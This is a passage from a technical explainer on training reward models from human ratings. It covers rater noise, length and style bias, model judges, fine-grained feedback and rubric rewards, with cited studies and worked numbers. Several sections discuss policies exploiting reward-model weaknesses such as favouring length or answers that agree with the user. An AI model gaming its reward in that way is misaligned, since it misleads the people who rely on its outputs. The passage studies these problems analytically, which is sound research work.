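| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 21% | 1.55 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% | 1.42 |
| Better | Above 1.5 | 33% | 1.10 |

Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together. Multiplying all of them by the same large number can keep lowering the loss, so the method penalizes large thresholds.

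Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets with seven-level ratings, using three base models and two benchmarks. The table averages the resulting 12 accuracies for each method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap for strong preferences | 69.1% | 1 |
| Larger loss for strong preferences | 69.4% | 2 |
| Fixed preference probabilities | 66.8% | 1 |
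| Learned thresholds, mirrored around zero | 71.1% | 7 |
| Learned thresholds, set independently | 67.6% | 0 |
| Learned thresholds, with a penalty for each one on the wrong side | 68.0% | 1 |

Learned thresholds did best overall when they were mirrored, so that "A is slightly better" covers the same size of gap as "B is slightly better". Mirroring is reasonable if the order of the outputs is random. Without it, learned thresholds did no better than the simple methods. A simpler method did best in four of the 12 settings, and each result comes from a single random seed.

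The paper also reports that the new method reduced the average size of ranking errors by 87% compared with the plain loss, from a score gap of 3.83 to 0.50. This is hard to interpret because the new method includes a penalty that keeps scores small. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by seven would make its errors seven times smaller without changing how it ranks any pair. The number of errors is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 433 to 282.

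### What careless ratings do to the scores

If raters are sometimes careless, the scores move closer together. Suppose raters prefer summary A to summary B with probability 0.9 when they are careful, but they are careful only 80% of the time ($\eta = 0.8$) and otherwise choose at random. A's expected share of the votes is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$, and the score gap falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52$.

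A is still ahead, and a developer who has estimated $\eta$ can correct the gap by modeling the coin flips in the loss, much as Christiano and colleagues did. The main drawback is that the developer needs more ratings. For a fairly even pair, detecting a preference with $\eta = 0.8$ takes about $1/0.8^2 = 1.6$ times as many.

Reward models can therefore tolerate much of this noise. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on one benchmark and didn't fall on the other. Replacing half of the labels lowered accuracy to 75.7% on the first benchmark and from 65.4% to 62.9% on the second.

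But that experiment spread the random labels evenly, whereas real raters are more likely to be careless with hard items. Suppose careful raters prefer a smooth summary to a rough one with probability 0.9, and a complete summary to an incomplete one with the same probability. A complete but rough summary should then tie with a smooth but incomplete one, if the score simply adds up the two qualities. Now compare two groups of raters with the same average care:

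| Care on smoothness | Care on completeness | Gap for smoothness | Gap for completeness | Smooth but incomplete beats complete but rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 76% |

In the second group, raters always notice rough prose but often don't check the paper. The reward model then scores the wrong summary clearly higher, even though each careless answer was equally likely to favour either summary. More ratings from the same people won't fix this. Easy golden questions won't reveal it either, because these raters are careful with easy items. A developer has to measure care separately for the judgements that take the most effort.

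### When good qualities come together

An overall rating doesn't show which qualities led the rater to give it. Suppose that in every training pair, the summary with one more important finding is also 100 words longer, and that raters' choices imply a score gap of 0.8. The reward model could fit this by adding 0.8 for each finding, 0.8 for each 100 words, or any split of the 0.8 between them. The loss is the same in every case, so more data of this kind can't show how much each quality affected the raters' choices.

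The two rules can give different scores when the policy writes something new. A summary with 300 extra words and no extra findings gains nothing if the rule counts findings, but gains 2.4 points if it counts words. The developer would want the network to count findings, but counting words is easier, so the network may well learn to do that instead.

Small reward models often learn such shortcuts. The benchmark RM-Bench includes hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style (*BiasReducer*, 2026). Of the 36 reward models that Afsharrad and colleagues trained, 34 ranked fewer than half of these pairs correctly, and the best ranked 54% correctly. On the easy pairs, in which the better answer also has the richer style, the models scored between 69% and 91%.

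The shortcut can come from a small imbalance in the data. In the stories that Fein and colleagues collected, the longer story won in 65% of pairs before they balanced the lengths. A reward model trained without balancing strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that further training on such a reward model greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

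### Corrections for length and style

The simplest correction for length bias is to drop pairs until the longer output wins half the time, but this can overcorrect. Suppose raters judge only completeness and pick the more complete summary 80% of the time. The longer summary is more complete in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the shorter one is more complete in the other 200. The longer summary then wins $0.8 \times 800 + 0.2 \times 200 = 680$ times, although raters don't care about length.

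To balance the set, the developer drops 360 of those 680 pairs at random. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more complete summary 65% of the time when it was longer and 89% of the time when it was shorter. A reward model trained on these pairs will learn to penalise length by $\ln(680/320) = 0.75$ points, a bias that was not in the original ratings.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where raters wanted the longer answer. A method that trained separate outputs for length and quality had the same problems.

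Another option is to write the score as quality plus a fixed amount per word, fit the sum to the ratings, and then use only the quality part. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines this with balanced sampling. The developer still has to decide how much of raters' preference for length is legitimate, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone. Other methods leave the training data unchanged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures features such as length, exclamation marks and bold text and corrects for them when the reward model scores an output.

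It is better to collect or create pairs that separate the two qualities. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for testing, with school mathematics questions whose correct answers can be short or padded to an average of 477 words. A reward model may respond to length, but padding shouldn't make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The study reports that removing a length signal from inside the network closed the gap without lowering accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used altered pairs for further training and reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by a modest 6.9%.

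For the tutoring summaries, a developer could take a good summary and make three altered copies. One would be padded, one would leave out the three schools but stay the same length, and one would be shorter but keep every finding. A statistician could confirm in a few minutes which copies are worse, because the developer already knows what changed. Several hundred such sets would provide the information that ordinary pairs lack.

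Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that if longer answers stop getting higher rewards, training will lead the model to exploit the reward model's other weaknesses more, such as giving higher scores to answers that agree with the user. So after each correction, the developer should also test several other features of the answers.

### Raters with different tastes

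A single score also combines the ratings of people with different tastes, such as the 69% who want plain language and the 31% who want technical detail. The minority's ratings narrow the gap in score between plain and technical summaries, but a policy trained to maximise that score will still write plainly every time, rather than 69% of the time.

Keeping only the majority's choice makes this worse. With nine raters per pair, it widens the score gap from 0.8 to 2.1. Some developers instead drop items on which raters disagree, as Kraus and Kroll note, but those are the items that would show how tastes differ.

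A better solution is to describe the reader in the reward model's input. The model can learn to score the same summary differently for a statistician and a parent only if the input says which of them asked. Reward models aren't very good at this yet. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well they handle diverse preferences, the best score-only model ranked 73% of chat pairs correctly. Accuracy was lower for picking the best of several answers, at 56% for chat and 45% for writing.

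### Scores or written reasoning

A developer can also use a model judge, which reads the outputs and writes its verdict as text. Some judges write only "A" or "B", and others write out their reasoning first. Judges that need no training on the developer's ratings are convenient. Written reasoning gives people something to inspect, but it makes the verdict more accurate on some tasks and not on others.

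On the stories in *LitBench*, models that output only a score and trained judges that output only a letter both reached 78%. Trained judges that reasoned first reached 72%, and the best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a judge that first writes its own criteria for each request, compared with about 78% for the best models that don't write out reasons. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that score-only models did better than judges that write text on long outputs overall, but worse on mathematical reasoning.

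*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that trained annotators had scored. Score-only models averaged 52.7% and judges without special training averaged 53.9%, both close to chance. The study's headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that reason first comes from one model on the English texts. The other two such models scored between 50% and 63%.

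The study has other weaknesses. It describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, but the lengths of the chosen English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the matching can't have been very close. Its results list identical English accuracies in seven of eight genres for two unrelated score-only models, which looks like a copying error. The score-only models were also trained on other kinds of data, including mathematics, whereas those in *LitBench* were trained on stories like the test stories. Together, the two studies suggest relevant training data matter more than whether a model writes out its reasons.

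Accuracy on a fixed test may not be the right basis for choosing a judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to imitate a larger reference judge of creative writing. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering matched the reference more often than judges that only gave an answer. The researchers then used the judges to train policies. The policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training moved the policy towards stories like it. The reference judge rated the policy trained by the answer-only judge higher in seven of eight settings. The average lead at the policies' best points was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

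Even among judges of the same type, a more accurate one could train a worse policy. One reasoning judge matched the reference 79.2% of the time, and further training raised this to 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. So it is worth saving several versions of a judge and testing each in a short training run.

The comparison between the two types is less certain, because the reference was an answer-only model trained on Reddit votes and may have given high scores to the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the policies' stories, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, no better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, which few readers would enjoy. No people rated the stories.

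### How well judges match experts

In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, an automated grader agreed with experts in the relevant occupation 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate degrees compare research reports. Its automated judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study had only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

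People often treat agreement between experts as the most that a judge could achieve, but a judge can do better than that. If every pair split the experts $p$ to $1-p$, two of them would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always took the majority's side would agree with an individual expert with probability $p$:

| Study | Two experts agree | Implied $p$, the best possible judge | Actual judge |
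|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 71% | 82% | 66% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 70% | 68% |

The *GDPval* grader is therefore more than five points below the best possible result, though that best result is lower than 82% if some pairs are much easier to judge than others.

Judges also share mistakes. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts and judges on literature reviews. Experts agreed with each other on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so usefulness wasn't just a matter of taste. Two judges from different companies agreed with each other over 70% of the time on every quality, even those where they matched experts poorly. The study concludes that both put too much weight on polish and too little on whether the cited papers support the claims, an error that adding a second judge would not have corrected.

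Judges agree much more when they have something to check against. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and used panels of judges to evaluate AI-written reviews. Correlations between judges were 0.90 to 0.93 when they only had to decide whether a review had found a planted error, but 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether some other criticism was valid. Judges with explicit criteria can also agree closely with people. In *MKA* (2026), an automated grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of pass-or-fail criteria.

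Ranking outputs correctly is also easier than grading them. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven current models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, using a 100-point rubric. Claude Opus 5.5's grades had the highest correlation with the assistants' grades, 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5's grades averaged only 6 points lower, but their correlation was 0.46. Claude Opus 5.5 is probably the more useful grader for training, where only differences in score matter, but its raw grades would be useless for deciding which projects pass. Some of the models' strictness may be due to their having no report of whether each project's code ran.

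### Whether judges repeat their verdicts

A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same output because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges graded the same items three times. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items. The judges in that study are now old, so the test is worth repeating on any new one.

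Average scores are steadier than individual ones. *MÖVE* (2026) graded 200 items ten times each with GPT-4o mini, another old model, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical difference between models ranked next to each other.

Repeating a verdict and averaging the results reduces this kind of noise but takes more computing. During training, Raychev and colleagues used a method that takes less: they showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Neither method corrects a judge that always rewards polish. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures repeatability and agreement with people separately, and developers should do the same.

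Measuring a grader's agreement with people takes a lot of expert time. Suppose an education statistician compares pairs of summaries from the current policy, spending an hour on each pair. If the grader's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 6.5 percentage points after 50 pairs and 3.2 points after 200 pairs, which take five weeks of full-time work. That is precise enough to reject a grader that is barely better than chance, but not to choose between two good ones based on a small difference in accuracy.

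## Deciding whether to ask raters for detail

A reward model trained on overall ratings has to infer what the raters liked. If a rater rejects a summary of the tutoring trial, the developer doesn't know which sentence she objected to, or whether she thought something was missing. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a summary has ten sentences and each is independently right with probability 0.95. All ten are right with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 40% of summaries contain an error, and those summaries contain an average of $0.5/0.40 = 1.25$ errors. If a rater rejects one of them without giving a reason, the developer can't tell which sentences are wrong, and each sentence is still about 88% likely to be right.

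The developer can still find the faults, because errors of the same kind recur. Suppose every summary has one sentence about sample size, and the developer suspects that these sentences are wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%. If raters mark that sentence right or wrong, the developer needs about 90 summaries to tell which rate is correct, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If raters only accept or reject whole summaries, the developer needs about 670 to tell a 46% rejection rate from a 40% one. In this example, one detailed label is as useful as about seven overall verdicts, so asking for detail is worthwhile if a detailed label costs less than seven verdicts.

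### Marking errors in answers

The best-known experiment on detailed feedback is now mainly of historical interest, because it used very small models. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had online workers mark errors in short answers to factual questions. Each question came with Wikipedia passages to check the answer against. The workers looked for three types of error, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each:

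| Type of error | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9%, on pairs of answers |

Workers highlighted the exact words that were wrong, but they seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often on whether a sentence contained an error, so the researchers used whole sentences instead. Workers agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing something. Because they found something missing in 75% of answers, chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement, so the 85% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.60.

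The first two reward models give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. The third gives the whole answer a score. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.3\sum_{\text{parts}} r_{\text{relevant}} + 0.5\sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{factual}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{complete}} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. The policy gets each reward at the end of the stretch of text that reward covers, which is how the method assigns credit.

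The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. A model answers that water takes longer to boil there, and adds that it boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. A single overall reward of −0.35 would discourage both sentences, although the second is right.

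But the detailed rewards add up to 0.9 for an answer that gets the question wrong, and each further sentence that is relevant and correct would add another 0.8. Summing rewards this way can therefore encourage a policy to write more. The relevance reward limited this. When the researchers removed it, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the policy copied large parts of the passages.

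Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on an overall reward model, which had learned from the same workers' choices between answers. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers from the policy trained on detailed feedback. They judged its answers more complete for 19.5% of questions and less complete for 9.5%. For overall quality, however, they preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy's on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

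So detailed feedback helped with the faults that the workers had marked, but there is only weak evidence that it improved the answers as a whole. The comparison also favored detailed feedback, because the overall reward model matched the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, and a more accurate reward model might have trained a better policy.

A second experiment in the same paper isolates credit assignment better, because both policies learned from the same automatic toxicity scorer. One policy got a reward for the whole text, and the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the overall reward apart from a constant, so the rewards differed only in timing. The most toxic of four outputs scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training on the overall reward and 0.081 after training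 on sentence rewards. The researchers tuned each version separately and ended up with a weaker penalty for drift in the sentence version, which may explain part of the gap.

### Using the marks to rewrite

Later work used raters' marks to guide rewriting. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed raters two long answers by Llama 3.1 8B to a question about a document. Raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. The model then rewrote an answer one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. The two versions in a pair differ mainly in one place, so the training signal is concentrated there.

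When people compared the resulting models, the one trained on these rewrites scored 169 Elo points higher than the one trained on choices, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. This estimate comes from 263 comparisons and has a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points.

Pinpointing each change seems to explain little of this gain. A model trained only on the original and the fully rewritten answer came within 22 points, well within the margin of error. The larger benefit probably came from having a better answer to learn from. The study included no model that rewrote its answers without human marks, so how much the raters contributed is unknown.

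Raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody asked the raters to mark every fault, so a rater may well agree with a mark she didn't make herself. That seems fair, but if raters don't mark every fault, a developer can't treat an unmarked sentence as correct, as a sentence-by-sentence reward model would require.

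### When overall verdicts did better

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared detailed feedback with overall verdicts on images that AI systems had generated from written prompts, and the overall verdicts worked better. The study used about 5,000 images. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it for a particular use, such as a T-shirt or a slide, and the average of their ratings was the overall verdict.

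One reward model predicted the verdict directly from the image and the prompt. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, then combined those predictions in a weighted sum to predict the verdict. Eight attributes described the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny. The other four described how well it matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt. People gave the verdicts, but AI systems produced the attribute labels by answering questions about each image.

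The direct model fitted people's verdicts better than the attribute models did when they trained on the same number of images, and its lead was larger when the researchers counted every attribute as a separate rating. None of the models was very good. In Collins and colleagues' graph, they scored between about 0.54 and 0.70 on a measure of how often a model ranks a good image above a bad one, where guessing gives 0.5.

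The researchers also generated new images for a preference test and selected 194 pairs on which the direct model and the 12-attribute model strongly disagreed. Three people looked at each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. Neither model had an advantage in this test, although the direct model had one earlier.

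Collins and colleagues suggest several explanations. The AI systems may have judged the attributes differently from people. Averaging the verdicts over T-shirts and slides may have obscured what people wanted. A weighted sum may be too simple a way to combine attributes, or the attributes may add nothing useful.

To narrow this down, they ran a second experiment that replaced people's verdicts with a fixed rule, so they knew what the verdict depended on. The rule checked whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes now did better than one that learned only the verdict. Adding the other five attributes made little difference, and using only those five made the model much worse.

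That result suggests that detail can help if the developer picks the right attributes and hurt otherwise. But the second experiment is easier than any real task, because the same AI system supplied both the attributes and the verdict, with no human disagreement involved. A direct test would have people label the attributes they cite as reasons for their verdicts.

### What the same budget buys

Collins and colleagues assumed in their cost comparison that every label costs the same. A budget of 6,000 labels would then cover either 6,000 overall verdicts or ratings of six attributes on each of 1,000 outputs. The developer also needs some overall verdicts to learn how the attributes combine, and collecting one per output would reduce the number of outputs to 857.

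Raters who review fewer outputs see fewer examples of rare flaws. If a flaw affects 1% of summaries, raters who give 6,000 overall verdicts will see it about 60 times, but raters who label attributes on 1,000 summaries will see it about ten times. Ten labelled examples may be more useful than 60 unexplained rejections, but if none of the six attributes covers the flaw, raters will have no way to mark it.

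Assuming that raters take as long to judge one attribute as to give an overall rating probably overstates the time needed for detail. In the preference test, people took 52.7 seconds to choose the better of two images. Comparing two images on a single attribute took 23.3 seconds on average, ranging from 12.8 seconds for "funny" to 56.1 seconds for "distorted". Each attribute was a separate task, so people had to look at the images afresh every time.

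Text takes longer to read, so the extra questions add proportionally less time. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters took 455 seconds to mark passages and choose between two answers, and 419 seconds to choose alone. Wu and colleagues report that detailed feedback and comparisons each required about six minutes and $1.65 per question. But in six minutes a worker either marked up and corrected one answer or compared every pair among four answers, so detailed feedback cost four times as much per answer.

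| Basis for the cost | Items with detail for the price of 6,000 overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| Six attributes, every label costs the same | 1,000 images |
| Wu and colleagues' time per answer | 1,500 answers |
| Six attributes, at Collins and colleagues' average time | 2,260 pairs of images |
| CH-Wang and colleagues' time per pair | 5,500 pairs of answers |

The last row is the best guide when raters have to read something long anyway, but a bad one when the detail requires new work. A rater who spends ten minutes reading two tutoring summaries might need only one more minute to mark the worst sentence in each. In contrast, a rater can quickly say which summary of a paper she prefers, but checking every number against the paper could take an hour.

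### One reward or a reward for every step

Results in mathematics seemed to settle the question in favour of detail. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of AI-written solutions. A model that learned from these labels to pick out correct solutions did about 8% better than one that learned only from whether the final answer was right, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Many researchers concluded that a single reward for a long sequence is a much weaker signal than a label for each step.

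Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this needn't be so. They consider a policy that takes $H$ steps, each with its own reward, where the developer sees only the total reward for each sequence. The developer looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals, then trains on those as if people had supplied them.

A fitted model can get a total right while scoring the opening 0.3 too high and the ending 0.3 too low. It can still rank openings correctly if, for example, the data contain two openings and two endings in all four combinations. If the model scores opening A 0.3 too high, it has to score both endings 0.3 too low to match A's totals. It then has to score opening B 0.3 too high to match B's totals, so both openings are overrated by the same amount and their order doesn't change.

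Jia and colleagues extend this reasoning to long sequences that pass through shared situations. They show that the error in the estimated quality of a new policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scored sequences, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. If the new policy takes a step in some situation twice as often as it appears in the data, and no other step has a higher ratio, then $C = 2$.

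$C$ compares single steps, whereas earlier analyses of overall feedback compared whole sequences. A policy that takes a particular step twice as often at each of 20 points will produce that exact sequence $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as often, so comparing whole sequences would make the bound useless. With single steps, the number of sequences needed grows only as a power of $H$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the increase from having only totals at one extra factor of $H$. For ten steps, that is a tenfold increase, the same order as the sevenfold increase in the ten-sentence example.

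These results rest on assumptions that don't fit written summaries well. One is that the overall reward is the sum of the step rewards. A summary that misstates the main finding is worthless to the school board even if its other nine sentences are perfect, so its true quality isn't the sum of its sentences' quality. All-or-nothing verdicts can also be very hard to learn from. A lock with ten dials of ten digits takes up to ten billion attempts if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most 100 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

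The proof also assumes that the data contain the situations the new policy will meet. For a model that writes word by word, the situation is all the text so far, and two summaries rarely have the same text beyond the first few words. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing single steps then amounts to comparing whole sequences. This makes the bound very weak, although step labels would have the same problem. In practice, a network can recognise similar sentences in different summaries, which the bound doesn't account for. The proof also requires that the true reward function be among the candidates, and that totals reflect true quality on average. The last condition fails if all the raters overlook the three schools.

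The data in this theory are also fixed in advance, whereas in the training loop the policy keeps writing new outputs, which raters may judge too. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that overall rewards are still enough in many such problems, but not in all. They construct a two-step problem with $d$ unknown quantities in which the number of trials needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with a reward after each step, but exponentially in $d$ with only the total. They also show that fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, which is close to what developers do, can fail completely in the worst case, because the policy can get stuck producing outputs whose ratings never correct the reward model's mistake.

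Worst cases don't show what usually happens, and nobody knows how closely essay rating resembles Chen and colleagues' example. The theory undermines the claim that long outputs always need step-by-step labels, but it doesn't guarantee that overall ratings will be enough for any particular task.

### Recovering detail from overall ratings

If overall ratings contain most of the information, a developer may be able to extract the detail from them without asking raters for it. One way is to measure how each sentence changes the average score of the finished output. The developer has a model finish a summary 20 times from its first three sentences and averages the overall scores of the results, then does the same from its first four sentences. If the average falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the fourth sentence gets a reward of −0.3.

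Jia and colleagues prove that if this change in the expected score is used as the step reward, the policy that maximises it also maximises the original reward. They also prove that using the expected score itself can favour the wrong policy.

A reward model can also learn from overall ratings how much each part of a response contributed. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a model that scores sentences but learns only from preferences between whole responses. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges every step of a solution and then the solution as a whole, but training rewards it only for getting the final judgement right. The step judgements should improve too, as long as getting the final judgement right depends on them.

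Neither approach can recover something that never affected the raters' verdicts. If raters don't notice that the three schools are missing, finishing the summary 20 times and scoring each version won't reveal the omission. Learned step rewards also give the policy more to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models that score steps can be biased, whereas a check of the final answer is hard to cheat if the checker is reliable. Essays have no such checker, so a developer should compare the recovered sentence scores with a few hundred human labels before training on them.

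Those labels needn't cover everything. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses schemes that label only every $k$th step, and notes that the hard part is getting correct labels, since anyone can read the steps. For summaries, it may be better to have an expert label every sentence in a small random sample of summaries, because the worst error could be in any sentence.

### When detail is worth paying for

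Asking raters for detail is worthwhile when they can locate the faults, the attributes explain the overall verdict, and raters label those attributes reliably. A developer can check all three conditions in a pilot, for example by having two raters each give an overall verdict and detailed labels on the same 200 summaries.

Some faults are omissions, which raters can't mark in the output. All ten sentences of the tutoring summary can be true even though it leaves out the three schools. Wu and colleagues had workers mark the sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. Raters of the tutoring summary could do the same with the paper's results section to show the developer what was missing. If raters often reject a summary but can't mark anything in it or in the paper, they may be objecting to the summary as a whole, for example because its order is confusing. An overall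 verdict is the right way to record that kind of objection.

To test whether the attributes explain the verdict, the developer can use one rater's attribute labels to predict the other rater's overall verdict. Suppose the two raters' overall verdicts agree on 75% of the summaries. If the predictions are right 73% of the time, the attributes capture nearly everything the raters share. If the figure is only 58%, the raters care about something that isn't on the list, and asking them for their reasons will be more useful than buying thousands of labels. With 200 summaries, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the pilot can detect a large gap but not a small one.

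To check reliability, the developer should calculate raters' agreement on each attribute separately, corrected for chance. Some attributes will turn out to be useless. In the image study, people were unsure which of two images was funnier 98.6% of the time. Careless labels also reduce the value of detail. With a rater care of 0.6, the developer needs about $1/0.6^2 = 2.8$ times as many labels for an evenly split attribute, which would cancel much of a sevenfold advantage.

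Some raters can supply more detail than others. If an education statistician screens the tutoring summaries before school board members choose among them, it makes sense to ask her for detail, because she can mark the findings that a summary omits or distorts. The board members probably need to give only an overall choice.

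## Combining overall verdicts with rubrics and written comments

Suppose the statistician marks what each tutoring summary omits and the board members say which summary they prefer. The developer then has two kinds of feedback but needs one training signal. The usual way to organise the detailed feedback is a rubric, a list of criteria for checking an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, which divide quality into yes-or-no questions. They also mention holistic rubrics, which give a single verdict and are therefore overall ratings.

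### Adding up the criteria

The simplest method is to check each criterion and add up the weights of those the output meets. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between requests that have different rubrics.

Suppose the weights are 3 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 2 for sources and 1 for clarity. A wrong answer that is complete, sourced and clear scores 5 out of 8. A correct, clear answer that is incomplete and has no sources scores 4. Training would therefore favour the wrong answer, although whoever chose the weights probably didn't intend that.

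Suppose an expert compares the two answers and prefers the correct one. Both are clear, so clarity cancels out. Her preference means correctness matters more than completeness and sources together, so its weight must be above 4. We couldn't learn this from the rubric alone, because it lists what matters but not how an expert would trade one quality for another.

### Learning the weights from verdicts

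With more verdicts, a developer can estimate all the weights, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into score differences. Suppose experts vote on four kinds of pairs, and the outputs in each pair differ only in the qualities listed:

| First output | Second output | Votes for the first | What the votes imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete and sourced, but wrong | 69% | Correctness − completeness − sources = 0.8 |
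| Complete | Incomplete | 73% | Completeness = 1.0 |
| Sourced | Unsourced | 73% | Sources = 1.0 |
| Clear | Unclear | 62% | Clarity = 0.5 |

The weight for correctness is then $0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.8$. Doubling all four weights gives 5.6, 2, 2 and 1, so only the original weight for correctness was wrong. With 100 votes on each kind of pair, the estimate of 5.6 has a standard error of about 0.8.

In practice, a developer would collect verdicts on ordinary outputs and fit all the weights at once. The result is a small reward model whose only inputs are the criteria. Like any reward model, it can't separate two qualities that always occur together.

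Better weights may change rankings less than one would expect. Four criteria, each met or missed, give 16 possible results and 120 pairs of different results. Raising the weight of correctness from 3 to 5.6 reverses the order of three pairs, breaks five ties, and leaves the other 112 pairs unchanged. In all three reversed pairs, a wrong answer had ranked above a correct one, so those pairs matter even though there are few of them.

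There is little evidence yet on how well learned weights work in training. The image models of Collins and colleagues learned their weights from overall verdicts and did no better than a model that predicted the verdict directly. Chen, Han and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2024 study by Hashemi and colleagues, in which rubrics with several dimensions reliably approximated human judgements. But in the main experiments on training with rubrics, people or language models choose the weights.

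### One grade with the rubric in view

Another option is to show a model judge the rubric, ask for one overall grade, and let the judge decide how much each criterion counts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with adding up scores for the individual criteria.

The researchers had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The models worked from a reference answer to each question, wrote seven or eight criteria on average, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the summed version, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. In the other version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a grade from 1 to 10.

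The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o mini. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question and learns from how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. Each group had 16 answers.

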